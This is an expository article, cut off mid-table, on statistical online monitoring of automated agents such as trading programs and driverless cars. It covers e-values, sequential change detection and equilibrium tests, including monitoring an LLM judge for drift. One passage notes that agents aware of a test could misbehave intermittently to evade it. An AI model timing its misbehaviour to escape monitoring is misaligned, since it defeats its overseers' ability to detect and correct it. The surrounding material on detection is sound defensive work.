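# Online monitoring of deployed multi-agent systems for departures from intended strategies, with examples from automated trading and autonomous driving

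## What does it mean for interacting agents to depart from an intended strategy?

Online monitoring of a multi-agent system means checking, while the system runs, whether its automated agents still behave as their operators intended. The agents may be trading algorithms on an exchange, driverless cars on a road, or other programs and machines whose results depend on one another's choices. Their behaviour can drift because of a software update, a change in the market or the traffic, or a learning algorithm that keeps adjusting after release. Statisticians, game theorists and engineers have developed methods for detecting such drift. These methods are based on different definitions of intended behaviour, so they differ in what counts as a departure from it.

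In one hypothetical case, a trading firm runs ten programs that buy and sell the same stock, and has told each to hold no more than 1,000 shares at any time. In another, a company runs driverless cars on a road where two lanes narrow into one, and has told the cars to take turns, one from the left lane and then one from the right.

An agent is a program or machine that chooses actions on its own, such as each trading program and each car here. An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the policy is fully predictable, one action in each situation has probability 1. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent, such as the profit on a trade or the time saved at the merge. The monitor is the procedure that observes the agents' behaviour as it happens and decides when to raise an alarm. It may run on a separate computer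 or inside one of the agents, as when a car tracks the cars around it.

### Four things an operator may intend

The intended strategy is the behaviour the operator wants. The operator may define it as a hard limit, a stated policy with probabilities, an equilibrium among the agents, or resemblance to past behaviour.

A hard limit forbids certain actions or states outright, so one violation is enough to establish a departure. For example, a trading program limited to 1,000 shares departs from its limit when it buys its 1,001st. To detect this, the monitor needs the limit and an accurate, current count of the program's holdings. It needs statistics only if the measurement is uncertain, such as when a sensor estimates the gap between two cars. Strict turn-taking between lanes is also a hard limit, because two cars in a row from the left lane violate it.

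A stated policy with probabilities is harder to check. Suppose the operator wants a car to give way with probability 0.8 whenever another car reaches the merge at the same moment. A single refusal shows very little, since the policy itself produces one refusal in five. Over 100 independent encounters, the policy leads to about 20 refusals, with a standard deviation of 4. If a car refuses 40 times, that is five standard deviations above the expected number, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The monitor needs the policy's probabilities and a record of the situation in which the car made each choice, but it does not need anyone's payoffs. If the policy gives an action a probability of zero, this works as a hard limit, and one occurrence is enough to show a departure.

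An operator may prescribe no particular actions and require only that the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, in which no agent would do better by changing its own behaviour alone. A departure then means that some agent could have gained, on average, by acting differently. To detect this, the monitor needs the payoffs, including counterfactual payoffs (what an agent would have received had it acted differently while the others acted as they did), but not the equilibrium strategies. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop separate tests for known payoffs and for a known policy. They name risk policies in automated trading and coordination rules in autonomous driving as possible uses, although their experiments are on small games and grid worlds.

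Finally, the operator may want the agents to go on behaving as they have so far. The monitor then needs a baseline, a record or model of normal behaviour, and a departure is a statistical difference from it. This is often the easiest intention to set up because nobody has to write down a policy or estimate payoffs. It is also the weakest, because programs that trade twice as often as usual on the day of an interest-rate decision may be doing what the firm wants, and a fault already present when the firm recorded the baseline will look normal.

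### Nash equilibrium at the merge

A small game makes the idea of equilibrium exact. Two cars reach the merge together, and each either goes or waits. The table gives invented payoffs between 0 and 1, with car A's payoff first in each cell.

| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.6 |
| **Car A waits** | 0.6, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If both go, they have to brake hard or they collide. If both wait, they lose time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, if agent $i$ follows $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, then

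$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i', \pi_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$, where $u_i$ is the agent's expected payoff.

"A waits, B goes" satisfies the condition. Car A receives 0.6 and would receive 0 if it went instead, while car B receives 1 and would receive 0.4 if it waited. "A goes, B waits" satisfies it for the same reason. There is also an equilibrium in which each car goes with probability one half. If the other car does this, going yields an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and waiting yields 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so neither car can gain by changing its strategy. This equilibrium is still dangerous, because both cars go in a quarter of all encounters.

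Taking turns gives each car 0.8 on average, which is better than the coin flips. The cars cannot take turns by choosing independently, because both cars' actions depend on whose turn it is. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Each agent receives a recommended action based on a common signal, and no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation.

Equilibrium is a demanding assumption about how real agents behave. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, give three reasons. Nash equilibrium assumes perfect rationality with respect to payoffs, it prescribes behaviour for every agent when a designer may control only one, and a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. All three apply at the merge, where an operator who asks only for "an equilibrium" has not ruled out the coin flips.

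### When each agent keeps its own rule

Suppose all ten trading programs buy up to their limits of 1,000 shares each. None has broken its rule, but the firm now holds 10,000 shares in one company, which may be more than anyone wanted. If each program also has a rule to sell after a 2% fall in the price, the first sales can push the price down far enough to make the others sell too, even though every program is again following its operator's instructions.

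Agents can also fail jointly even when each one acts with the correct probabilities. Suppose each car at the merge has the policy of going half the time, but a programming error gives both cars the same sequence of random numbers. Both then go in half of their encounters and wait in the other half. Each car's record matches its policy, so a monitor that checks the cars one at a time detects no departure, but the average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) note that modelling each agent separately assumes that agents choose independently, and that correlated choices may call for a model of the group. An operator who cares about a joint outcome therefore has to state the intention jointly, for instance as a limit on the firm's total holdings, and give the monitor access to all the agents involved.

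One agent's change can also make another agent's behaviour unsuitable. For example, if both cars start at the earlier equilibrium, in which they flip independent coins, an update might make car B more timid, so that it goes only 20% of the time. Car B's expected payoff stays the same, because going and waiting still bring it 0.5 each. For car A, going now brings 0.8 and waiting brings 0.44. Its unchanged coin flip brings 0.62, so it could gain 0.18 by always going. A monitor that tests for equilibrium would therefore flag car A, even though only car B changed, while a monitor that compares each car with its stated policy would flag car B. Each alarm would be correct about the hypothesis being tested, but an engineer who read either one as a finding of fault could be misled.

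If car A learns from experience, it will start to go more often, which in turn changes the conditions for car B. Young, in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, says that interactive learning is harder than learning by a single agent because the act of learning changes the thing to be learned. Albrecht and Stone list modelling changing behaviour among the field's open problems.

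### False alarms and delay

A statistical monitor looks for evidence against a null hypothesis, here that the agents still follow the intended strategy. For the car that should give way, the null hypothesis is that it still does so with probability 0.8. A false alarm is one raised when the null hypothesis is true. Detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between the start of a departure and the alarm. The absence of an alarm does not prove the null hypothesis, because a departure may be too small or too recent to detect.

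Most monitors have a threshold for how much evidence they require, and raising it reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated measurements that average 0 at first and 0.1 after the 500th, with random noise ten times as large as the shift. The change is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the detector raises the alarm 60 measurements after the change. A threshold of 1 would detect a real change sooner, but in this run it raises a false alarm at measurement 112. Whether a delay of 60 measurements is acceptable depends on the application, since it lasts two months if the monitor receives one measurement a day and one second if it receives 60 a second.

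These figures come from a single simulated run, so they are not averages. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) illustrates the same shift with a different detector and threshold, and the alarm comes about 500 measurements after the change. Small departures are slow to detect, and the delay in any one case depends heavily on chance.

Online monitoring faces this trade-off in a way that other kinds of checking do not, because a monitor has only the data up to the present and must repeatedly decide whether to act on them. Before release, developers can run the agents in simulation, repeat a difficult situation as often as they like, and hold back a version that fails, but they have to guess which other agents and conditions the system will meet. Auditors who review the system later have the complete record, including data from after the change, and can work out when the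 change began, but they can no longer prevent the harm.

### Where the methods come from

Part of the statistical theory dates from the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a decision problem that the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, in which the number of observations is not fixed in advance. The test in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) compares two hypotheses as the data arrive and stops once the evidence for one is strong enough. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

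Wald's test assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true from the first observation. But a factory machine may run well for weeks and then go wrong. Walter Shewhart's control charts, which were already used to detect such changes, raise an alarm when a measurement falls outside set limits. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, such a chart does not use earlier measurements and can be very slow to detect a small change. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time instead. The example from Xie and colleagues uses Page's detector.

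Game theorists have also studied testing as a way for the players themselves to learn. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) models players who each hold a hypothesis about their opponents' strategies, test it often against their opponents' recent actions, and adopt a new one when it fails. The paper shows that play is then close to equilibrium most of the time, even if the players initially know nothing about one another's strategies or payoffs.

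In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, first presented in 2015, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) developed a practical algorithm for testing such hypotheses. The hypothesis is a function that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action the other agent might choose next. These probabilities can change at every step, which makes simply counting actions unreliable. In the paper's five-step illustration, the agent's chosen actions had hypothesised probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their product is about 0.0005, but with three actions to choose from at each step, any one sequence is improbable even if the hypothesis is correct. The monitor therefore has to compare the result with what a correct hypothesis would usually produce.

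The algorithm finds this out by simulation:

1. At each step it draws an artificial action from the hypothesised probabilities, and so builds up an artificial record next to the real one.
2. It scores both records for how well they fit the hypothesis and computes the average difference between the scores.
3. It generates further artificial records, 50 in most of the reported experiments, and compares them with the first artificial record in the same way. This gives the range of differences that chance alone produces.
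4. It fits a bell curve, which may be lopsided, to those differences. It rejects the hypothesis if the curve's height at the real difference is less than 1% of its height at the peak.

For a normal distribution, the 1% cut-off lies about three standard deviations from the mean, and values fall beyond it by chance alone about 0.24% of the time.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With suitable scores, the algorithm's accuracy was often close to 100%. A score based only on how often the agent chose each action did very badly when the hypothesis was wrong, because the long-run action frequencies were similar across all the simulated behaviours.

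The algorithm worked less reliably with agents that react to others. In tests on 78 two-by-two games, it had mixed success at rejecting wrong hypotheses about such agents, because it can only use the behaviour that the interaction happens to bring out. For example, if the other cars at a merge always give way, their past behaviour does not show what they would do when challenged. Accuracy improved when the observing agent acted at random, which provoked a wider range of responses, but few operators would want a car to act at random in traffic.

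The algorithm's guarantee is also asymptotic. The proof shows that the fluctuations of the test statistic approach a normal distribution as the number of observations grows, but it does not bound the chance of a false alarm after 50 or 500 actions. The reported accuracy is the share of time steps at which the decision was right, but an operator who takes a car off the road at the first rejection needs to know the chance of any false rejection during the whole monitoring period.

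*Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013; journal version 2017) gives a guarantee for a finite number of observations. Its test counts how often each agent took each action and checks whether those frequencies form an approximate equilibrium. The test must allow some slack because no finite record can distinguish an equilibrium from strategies arbitrarily close to it. With a slack of 0.1 on payoffs between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of error, the formula requires about 74,000 rounds for two agents with two actions each, and only about 111,000 for 100 agents with ten actions each.

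The guarantee holds for one test on a record whose length the observer chose beforehand. A firm that ran a fresh test with a 5% error rate on each of 252 trading days would get about 13 false alarms a year from agents that followed their intended strategy. Repeating the test on one growing record also adds to the chance of a false alarm with each look. Gauthier and colleagues liken this to p-hacking, analysing data repeatedly until a result looks significant. Their tests use e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid however often the monitor checks it.

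## How can a monitor check a known policy after every decision?

If an operator has stated a policy as probabilities, a monitor can compare the agent's actions with it from the first decision. Ordinary significance tests are badly suited to this because each repetition of the test as the record grows adds to the risk of a false alarm.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

Suppose a trading agent should place 10% of its orders aggressively, at a price that trades at once, and the other 90% passively, at a price that has to wait for a buyer or seller. After $n$ orders, of which $k$ were aggressive, a z-test computes how many standard deviations lie between the observed and the expected number:

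$$z = \frac{k - 0.1n}{\sqrt{0.09n}}$$

If the agent follows its policy, $z$ falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time at any one large $n$. A monitor that checks at $n$ orders and again at $2n$ has about an 8% chance of raising a false alarm, and further checks increase that chance. Checks at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 orders each add a nearly separate 5% risk, because each record makes up only 1% of the next. A monitor that never stops checking is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

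Statisticians have warned about this for decades. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), William Feller noticed the problem in research on extrasensory perception in 1940, and Francis Anscombe named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The practice remains common. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

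Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on a monitoring task from the AI industry, where companies often use one language model as a judge to score the output of another. To detect changes in the judge, Li's monitor has it re-score items from a fixed set of 200 that people have already rated, and tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. Each simulated stream has 1,200 items, with one re-scoring for every five. In the streams with a change, a newer and slightly more lenient model replaces the judge at item 300. Li ran 60 streams per condition on each of two datasets, chatbot answers and summaries.

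| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams (answers / summaries) | Changes detected | Median delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated at every re-scoring | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Page–Hinkley test with a calibrated threshold | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 |
| E-values with a 10% limit on false alarms | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 |

After about 240 looks, the z-test had raised a false alarm on most unchanged streams. It was also by far the fastest at detecting the change, but its alarm came before the change in 16 of the 60 changed streams of answers and 10 of the 60 changed streams of summaries. The Page–Hinkley test, which adds up evidence over time, kept false alarms low after Li set its threshold on 60 further unchanged streams, but it missed most of the changes. The e-value method needed no such calibration. Li did not include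 a z-test with a stricter threshold, so the comparison does not show how much of the e-value method's extra delay was necessary to reduce false alarms.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bet in which a gambler pays 1 for a ticket whose payoff depends on the agent's next action. If the null hypothesis is true, the ticket pays back at most 1 on average, so the gambler cannot reliably profit. If the gambler makes a large profit anyway, that is evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

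To construct such a bet against a stated policy, the monitor needs an alternative, which is a guess about how a departing agent would behave. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the intended policy and $q(a)$ its probability under the alternative. When the agent takes action $a_t$ at decision $t$, the e-value is

$$e_t = \frac{q(a_t)}{p(a_t)}$$

The likelihood ratio is above 1 if the action is more likely under the alternative, and below 1 if it is more likely under the intended policy. The guarantee against false alarms follows in four steps.

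1. If the agent follows the intended policy, it takes each action with probability $p(a)$, so the average e-value is $\sum_a p(a) \times q(a)/p(a) = \sum_a q(a) = 1$.
2. The gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything on each new bet. After $t$ decisions the wealth is $M_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots \times e_t$. This running product is the evidence process.
3. Just before decision $t$, the wealth $M_{t-1}$ is a known number and the next factor averages 1. The average of $M_t$, given everything so far, is therefore $M_{t-1}$. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.
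4. Suppose the gambler quits as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $n$ decisions at the latest. Every bet was fair, so the average wealth on quitting is still 1. Wealth is never negative, so the runs that reached $1/\alpha$ contribute at least $1/\alpha$ times their probability to that average. Their probability is therefore at most $\alpha$.

The argument works for every $n$, so it also covers a monitor that never stops:

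$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } t) \le \alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100, and an agent that keeps to its policy has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering one. The guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning it holds however often anyone checks the evidence and whenever they stop. Wald's test of 1945 uses the same ratio, but it can also end by accepting the null hypothesis, while this monitor either raises an alarm or continues.

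### An example with orders

Suppose the trading agent now places 20% of its orders aggressively instead of 10%, and the monitor tests for exactly this alternative. Each passive order multiplies the evidence by 0.8/0.9 = 0.889, and each aggressive order multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2. Under the intended policy, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, as required.

Because the factors multiply, it is easiest to follow the logarithm of the evidence, which grows by addition. When the agent departs in this way, the average change per decision is

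$$0.8 \ln 0.889 + 0.2 \ln 2 = 0.0444$$

This number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the alternative from the intended policy. In general it is $\sum_a q(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$, the average evidence against $p$ from each action drawn from $q$. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

The natural logarithm of the threshold, 100, is 4.605, so the evidence takes an average of roughly 4.605/0.0444 = 104 decisions to reach it. The actual average is slightly higher because the last factor usually carries the evidence past the threshold. No single order can more than double the evidence, so this overshoot is at most ln 2 = 0.693 on the log scale, and the average delay is at most (4.605 + 0.693)/0.0444 = 119 decisions. Individual delays vary widely, with a standard deviation of around 75 decisions by a common approximation.

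Equivalently, the monitor can count orders. The table gives the number of aggressive orders that would bring the evidence to 100.

| Orders so far | Aggressive orders expected under the policy | Expected after the departure | Needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 35 |

If the monitor had been set in advance to check only once, after 100 orders, 19 aggressive orders would have been enough for a test with a 1% error rate. Because it checks after every order, it needs two more aggressive orders at that point.

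The overshoot also makes the test slightly stricter than necessary. The evidence is between 100 and 200 when it crosses the threshold, so the true chance of a false alarm is between 0.5% and 1%. A tenfold stricter limit raises the threshold to 1,000 but adds only about 52 decisions to the delay, because the delay depends on the threshold's logarithm.

No other calculation would detect a departure much sooner. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves a lower bound on the delay of any test that limits false alarms to $\alpha$ and is certain to detect a departure eventually. For independent observations, the bound is about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the KL divergence as $\alpha$ becomes small. In the example, this is the figure of 104.

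All these delays are for an agent that has departed from its policy since the first decision. A departure that begins later takes longer to detect, because the evidence of a departure usually shrinks while the agent behaves as intended.

### Policies that depend on the situation

Real policies usually depend on circumstances. The trading agent might have to place 10% aggressive orders in a calm market and 40% in a volatile one. The monitor then uses the probabilities for the state $s_t$ in which the agent made its choice:

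$$e_t = \frac{q(a_t \mid s_t)}{p(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The average is 1 in every state for the same reason as before, so Ville's inequality still applies. The monitor does not need a model of how the market moves from one state to another, and the states need not be independent. But it needs an accurate record of the state the agent observed. If the monitor labels a volatile market as calm, it will mistake correct behaviour for a departure.

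Gauthier and colleagues develop this test for stochastic games, in which the agents' joint actions influence the next state. They test whether the agents follow a given policy because checking directly for equilibrium in these games would require knowing everything that would have happened after every alternative choice. The policy may be an equilibrium that the operator has computed.

Their Theorem 3.4 gives a bound on the average delay:

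$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \le \frac{\ln b + C}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of decisions until the alarm, $b$ is the threshold, and $C$ is the most that one action can change the logarithm of the evidence. The denominator is the average KL divergence across states, weighted by how often the departing agent encounters each state in the long run. If the trading agent departs only in calm markets, and makes a quarter of its decisions in them, the average divergence falls from 0.0444 to 0.0111 and the bound rises from 119 decisions to 477.

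The theorem's limit on the average delay can fail when states last a long time. Its proof treats each new state as a fresh draw from the long-run distribution, but a market that is volatile now will probably still be volatile at the next order. Suppose calm spells last 1,000 decisions on average and volatile spells 3,000. Three times out of four, monitoring begins in a volatile spell, and no evidence can arrive until that spell ends, which takes another 3,000 decisions on average. The average delay is then more than 2,000 decisions, far above the supposed limit of 477.

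Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, give the exact relationship, which has an additional term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln M_\tau] = \overline{\mathrm{KL}} \times \mathbb{E}[\tau] + \mathbb{E}[\omega(s_0) - \omega(s_\tau)]$$

The function $\omega(s)$ measures how much more evidence than usual the monitor will gather, on average, if it starts from state $s$. It is negative when $s$ starts a long uninformative spell, which lengthens the delay. The extra term stays bounded as the threshold rises, so Theorem 3.4 gives the right delay to a first approximation when the threshold is very high. An operator with an ordinary threshold and slowly changing conditions should allow for the extra waiting time. The guarantee against false alarms still holds because it does not depend on how the states change.

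### When the alternative is unknown

Operators rarely know how an agent will go wrong, so they have to guess the alternative. A wrong guess doesn't increase false alarms, because the e-value averages 1 under the intended policy whatever the alternative is, but it can slow or prevent detection. If the alternative is 20% aggressive orders and the agent places 15%, the evidence grows by only 0.0039 per decision, and an alarm takes about 1,200 decisions, compared with about 376 under the correct alternative. If fewer than 14.5% of the agent's orders are aggressive, the evidence tends to shrink, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm.

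One solution is a mixture, in which the gambler divides the initial stake among several alternatives and lets each share grow or shrink separately. The total evidence is then the weighted sum of the separate products. Gauthier and colleagues prove that if the true behaviour is among the alternatives and has weight $w$, the numerator of the delay bound increases by $\ln(1/w)$. In the order example, the bound rises from 119 decisions to 156 with five equally weighted alternatives, and only to 223 with 100. A similar result holds for a continuous range of alternatives, but the increase then depends on how much weight lies near the true behaviour.

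*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a mixture test for counts in several categories. The test has been used in online experiments to check whether software assigns users to each version of a product in the planned proportions. This is the same statistical problem as checking an agent's actions against a fixed policy.

The monitor can also estimate the alternative from the agent's earlier actions and use that estimate for the next bet, which statisticians call the plug-in method. It must fix each estimate before it sees the action the estimate will be applied to. It must also give every possible action a positive probability under the alternative. If the agent takes an action that was given zero probability, the evidence falls to zero and stays there regardless of later actions. Ramdas and colleagues call this mistake "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing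 the estimates slightly to prevent it.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses plug-in tests in a setting where the agents monitor one another. The players agree on a cooperative strategy with random choices, and each can observe the others' actions but not the probabilities behind them. If a test detects a departure, everyone switches permanently to a punishment strategy. Small departures can go undetected, but they bring little benefit. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a player whose action probabilities always stay within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the agreed ones can gain at most 0.05 on average.

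Capitaine and colleagues designed their anytime-valid test for departures that stay the same over time. A player who knows about the test could misbehave only now and then. To deter such players, they propose running a separate test on each block of a fixed number of rounds. This approach can handle arbitrary departures, but it has no overall limit on false alarms because each new block adds another chance of error. An operator whose agents might learn to evade the monitor therefore has to choose between protection against arbitrary departures and an overall limit on false alarms.

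### Experiments with grid soccer and predators

Smaller departures take much longer to detect. In the order example, a monitor that uses the correct alternative in each case needs about 104 decisions to detect an increase from 10% to 20% aggressive orders, 376 for an increase to 15%, and 8,500 for an increase to 11%. For small departures, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change roughly quadruples the delay.

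Gauthier and colleagues tested this relationship in two simulated games. In the first, an attacker carries a ball across a 5 × 4 grid towards a goal while a defender tries to steal it. Each player can move in four directions or wait, and the defender's moves fail a quarter of the time. They computed an equilibrium policy for the attacker, then made a timid version by cutting the probability of advancing by 90% and adding the difference to the probability of retreating or waiting. On an open path, for example, the equilibrium attacker advances with probability 0.96 and the timid one with probability 0.096.

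The monitored attacker played a blend of the two, with a share $\varepsilon$ of timid play from 0.05 to 0.5. For each share, the researchers ran 150 trials with a threshold of 20, which limits false alarms to 5%. The average detection time followed the predicted $1/\varepsilon^2$ curve. The researchers scaled this curve to match the result at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the experiment supports the predicted shape but does not test the absolute delays. They also gave the monitor the exact blend to look for.

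The second experiment removed that advantage. Three predators chase one prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and the intended policy for each predator is to choose each of five actions with probability 0.2. One predator instead follows a blend of this policy and a chasing rule, under which a move towards the prey is ten times as likely as a neutral one. The share of chasing in the blend ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. The monitor was given the chasing rule but not the share, so it used a mixture of five candidate shares from 0.1 to 0.9. The detection time again followed $1/\varepsilon^2$, even though most of the true shares were not among the candidates.

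In a sample run with 60% chasing, the evidence rose from 1 to 9.5 over four moves towards the prey, dropped to 4.3 when the predator stayed where it was, and reached 30 after three more moves towards the prey. This was above the threshold of 20, so the monitor raised an alarm after eight moves. Two moves later the evidence had fallen to 4.5. The alarm still stands because the guarantee covers the first crossing, but somebody who looked only at the final figure would have missed that crossing.

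Both experiments tested the monitor under ideal conditions, with an exactly known policy, perfectly recorded actions and a departure of constant size. The results support the mathematics, but they do not show how well the test would perform on a stock exchange or a road.

### Actions with probability zero

If an agent takes an action that has zero probability under the intended policy but not under the alternative, the e-value for that action has zero in its denominator. The evidence against the intended policy becomes infinite, and the monitor raises an alarm at once, as it would for a breach of a hard limit.

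Computed equilibrium policies often contain such zeros because a player gains nothing from an inferior action. Without smoothing, the monitor might have detected a timid attacker in the soccer game at its first retreat, and the experiment would not have shown how evidence accumulates. Gauthier and colleagues therefore mixed 5% of purely random play into the equilibrium policy, which gives each of the five actions a probability of at least 1%. Even so, when half of the play is timid, a single retreat on an open path multiplies the evidence by about 23, enough to cross the threshold of 20 from the starting value of 1.

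An operator who copies this technique has to smooth the agent's actual policy as well as the monitor's version of it. For example, an attacker might always advance on an open path, as its operator intends, while the monitor's smoothed policy gives advancing a probability of 0.96. If one of the alternatives gives it 0.99, each correct move multiplies the evidence for that alternative by 1.03, and the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm. If a faulty log can show a forbidden action that never happened, the null hypothesis should also include the probability of that error.

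A monitor that checks only for prohibited actions may also miss earlier signs of a problem. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compares two detectors on simulated agents in regulated finance, with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. The detector that compared the observed frequencies of all eight with their expected frequencies gave a warning a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for the detector that counted only prohibited actions. Both had a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The first detector's advantage comes partly from the simulation's design, because the agents always changed their mix of permitted actions before they turned to the prohibited one. An agent that went straight to the prohibited action would not produce this early signal.

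### When the operator cannot state the probabilities

The likelihood-ratio test requires $p(a \mid s)$ for each action the agent takes. This is easy to obtain if the agent's software computes a probability for every action before choosing one. The operator can then run an approved copy of the software on the same inputs and record the probabilities. If the approved software is deterministic, any difference between its output and the agent's action is a violation.

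A monitor can also work when the operator specifies only a range, such as at most 10% aggressive orders. The e-values from the order example average at most 1 for every permitted share, so Ville's inequality still holds. For an agent that places 5% aggressive orders, the average is 0.95 × 0.889 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.94, and the evidence tends to shrink faster. For more complicated sets of permitted policies, Ramdas and colleagues describe a method that runs a separate bet against each policy and uses the lowest wealth as the evidence. An alarm then means that the data are incompatible with every permitted policy.

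The operator may instead estimate the probabilities from past behaviour, but the guarantee then applies to the estimate, not the true policy. If 11% of the agent's orders have always been aggressive but the operator estimates 10%, the limit on false alarms in the example rises from 1% to about 3%. A mixture that includes 11% as an alternative would be certain to raise an alarm eventually, after thousands of decisions, even though the agent had not changed. More data would not solve this, because a longer record makes even a tiny error in the estimate detectable.

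An operator needs either a reliable estimate or a permitted range to use the test. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe combining the test with their payoff-based test for equilibrium as an open problem.

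## How can a monitor work from payoffs when the intended policy is unknown?

Operators may want agents to settle into an equilibrium without knowing which one the agents will reach. The monitor then has no intended action probabilities to compare with the agents' behavior. It can still check whether any agent could get a higher payoff by acting differently, and Gauthier and colleagues base their payoff test on this.

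### Betting that an agent could have done better

After each round, the monitor takes one agent and one alternative action. If the agent received a payoff of $r_t$ and the counterfactual payoff for the alternative is $r'_t$, the monitor calculates the difference:

$$X_t = r_t - r'_t$$

In the merge game, for example, the monitor might compare car A's choices with the alternative "go". If both cars wait, car A receives 0.4 but would have received 1 by going, so $X_t$ is −0.6. If car A waits while car B goes, car A receives 0.6 but would have received 0 by going, so $X_t$ is 0.6. If car A goes, its action is the alternative, so $X_t$ is 0.

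In an equilibrium, $X_t$ averages zero or more for every agent and every alternative. A negative average means that the agent would have done better with the alternative. The monitor bets on a negative average with the e-value

$$e_t = 1 - \lambda X_t$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so $X_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and the e-value cannot be negative. If the agents are in equilibrium, it averages at most 1. The monitor multiplies these e-values into an evidence process, and Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm.

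The bet size $\lambda$ is the share of the gambler's wealth at risk in each round. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an $X_t$ of −0.6 raises the evidence by 6% and an $X_t$ of 0.6 lowers it by 6%. With $\lambda = 1$, the same values of $X_t$ change it by 60%.

The monitor runs one evidence process for each agent and alternative, so there are four at the merge. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, it allows each process a 1.25% chance, which gives a threshold of 4/0.05 = 80.

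This test can detect a failure that a check of each car's policy misses. In the earlier example, identical random numbers made both cars go or both wait, so each car received 0.2 on average but would have received 0.5 by always going. For the alternative "go", $X_t$ is −0.6 when both cars wait and 0 when both go. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the evidence grows by 18% each time both cars wait and passes 80 after 27 such encounters, or about 54 encounters in total.

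If the cars take turns, however, $X_t$ is never negative and the test raises no alarm, even though turn-taking is not a Nash equilibrium. The test detects only missed gains, so it cannot confirm that the agents choose independently.

### How large a bet should the monitor make?

Suppose an agent could gain at least $\eta$ per round, on average, by switching to the alternative. Gauthier and colleagues call $\eta$ the slack parameter, and it is the margin between an equilibrium and a departure. For a given margin, the hardest case for the gambler is when $X_t$ takes only its extreme values, −1 and 1, because large losses do the most damage to compounding wealth. The gambler is then betting on a biased coin and, with a margin of 0.1, wins 55% of the time.

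In this worst case, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

$$g(\lambda) = \frac{1+\eta}{2}\ln(1+\lambda) + \frac{1-\eta}{2}\ln(1-\lambda)$$

per round. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda = \eta$, so the best bet equals the margin. With a margin of 0.1, a bet of 0.1 yields growth of 0.0050 per round. A bet of 0.2 makes the evidence shrink slightly, even though the odds still favour the gambler.

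Most games are less extreme. Gauthier and colleagues ran experiments on a game in which two players each choose action 0 or action 1. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses 0** | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |
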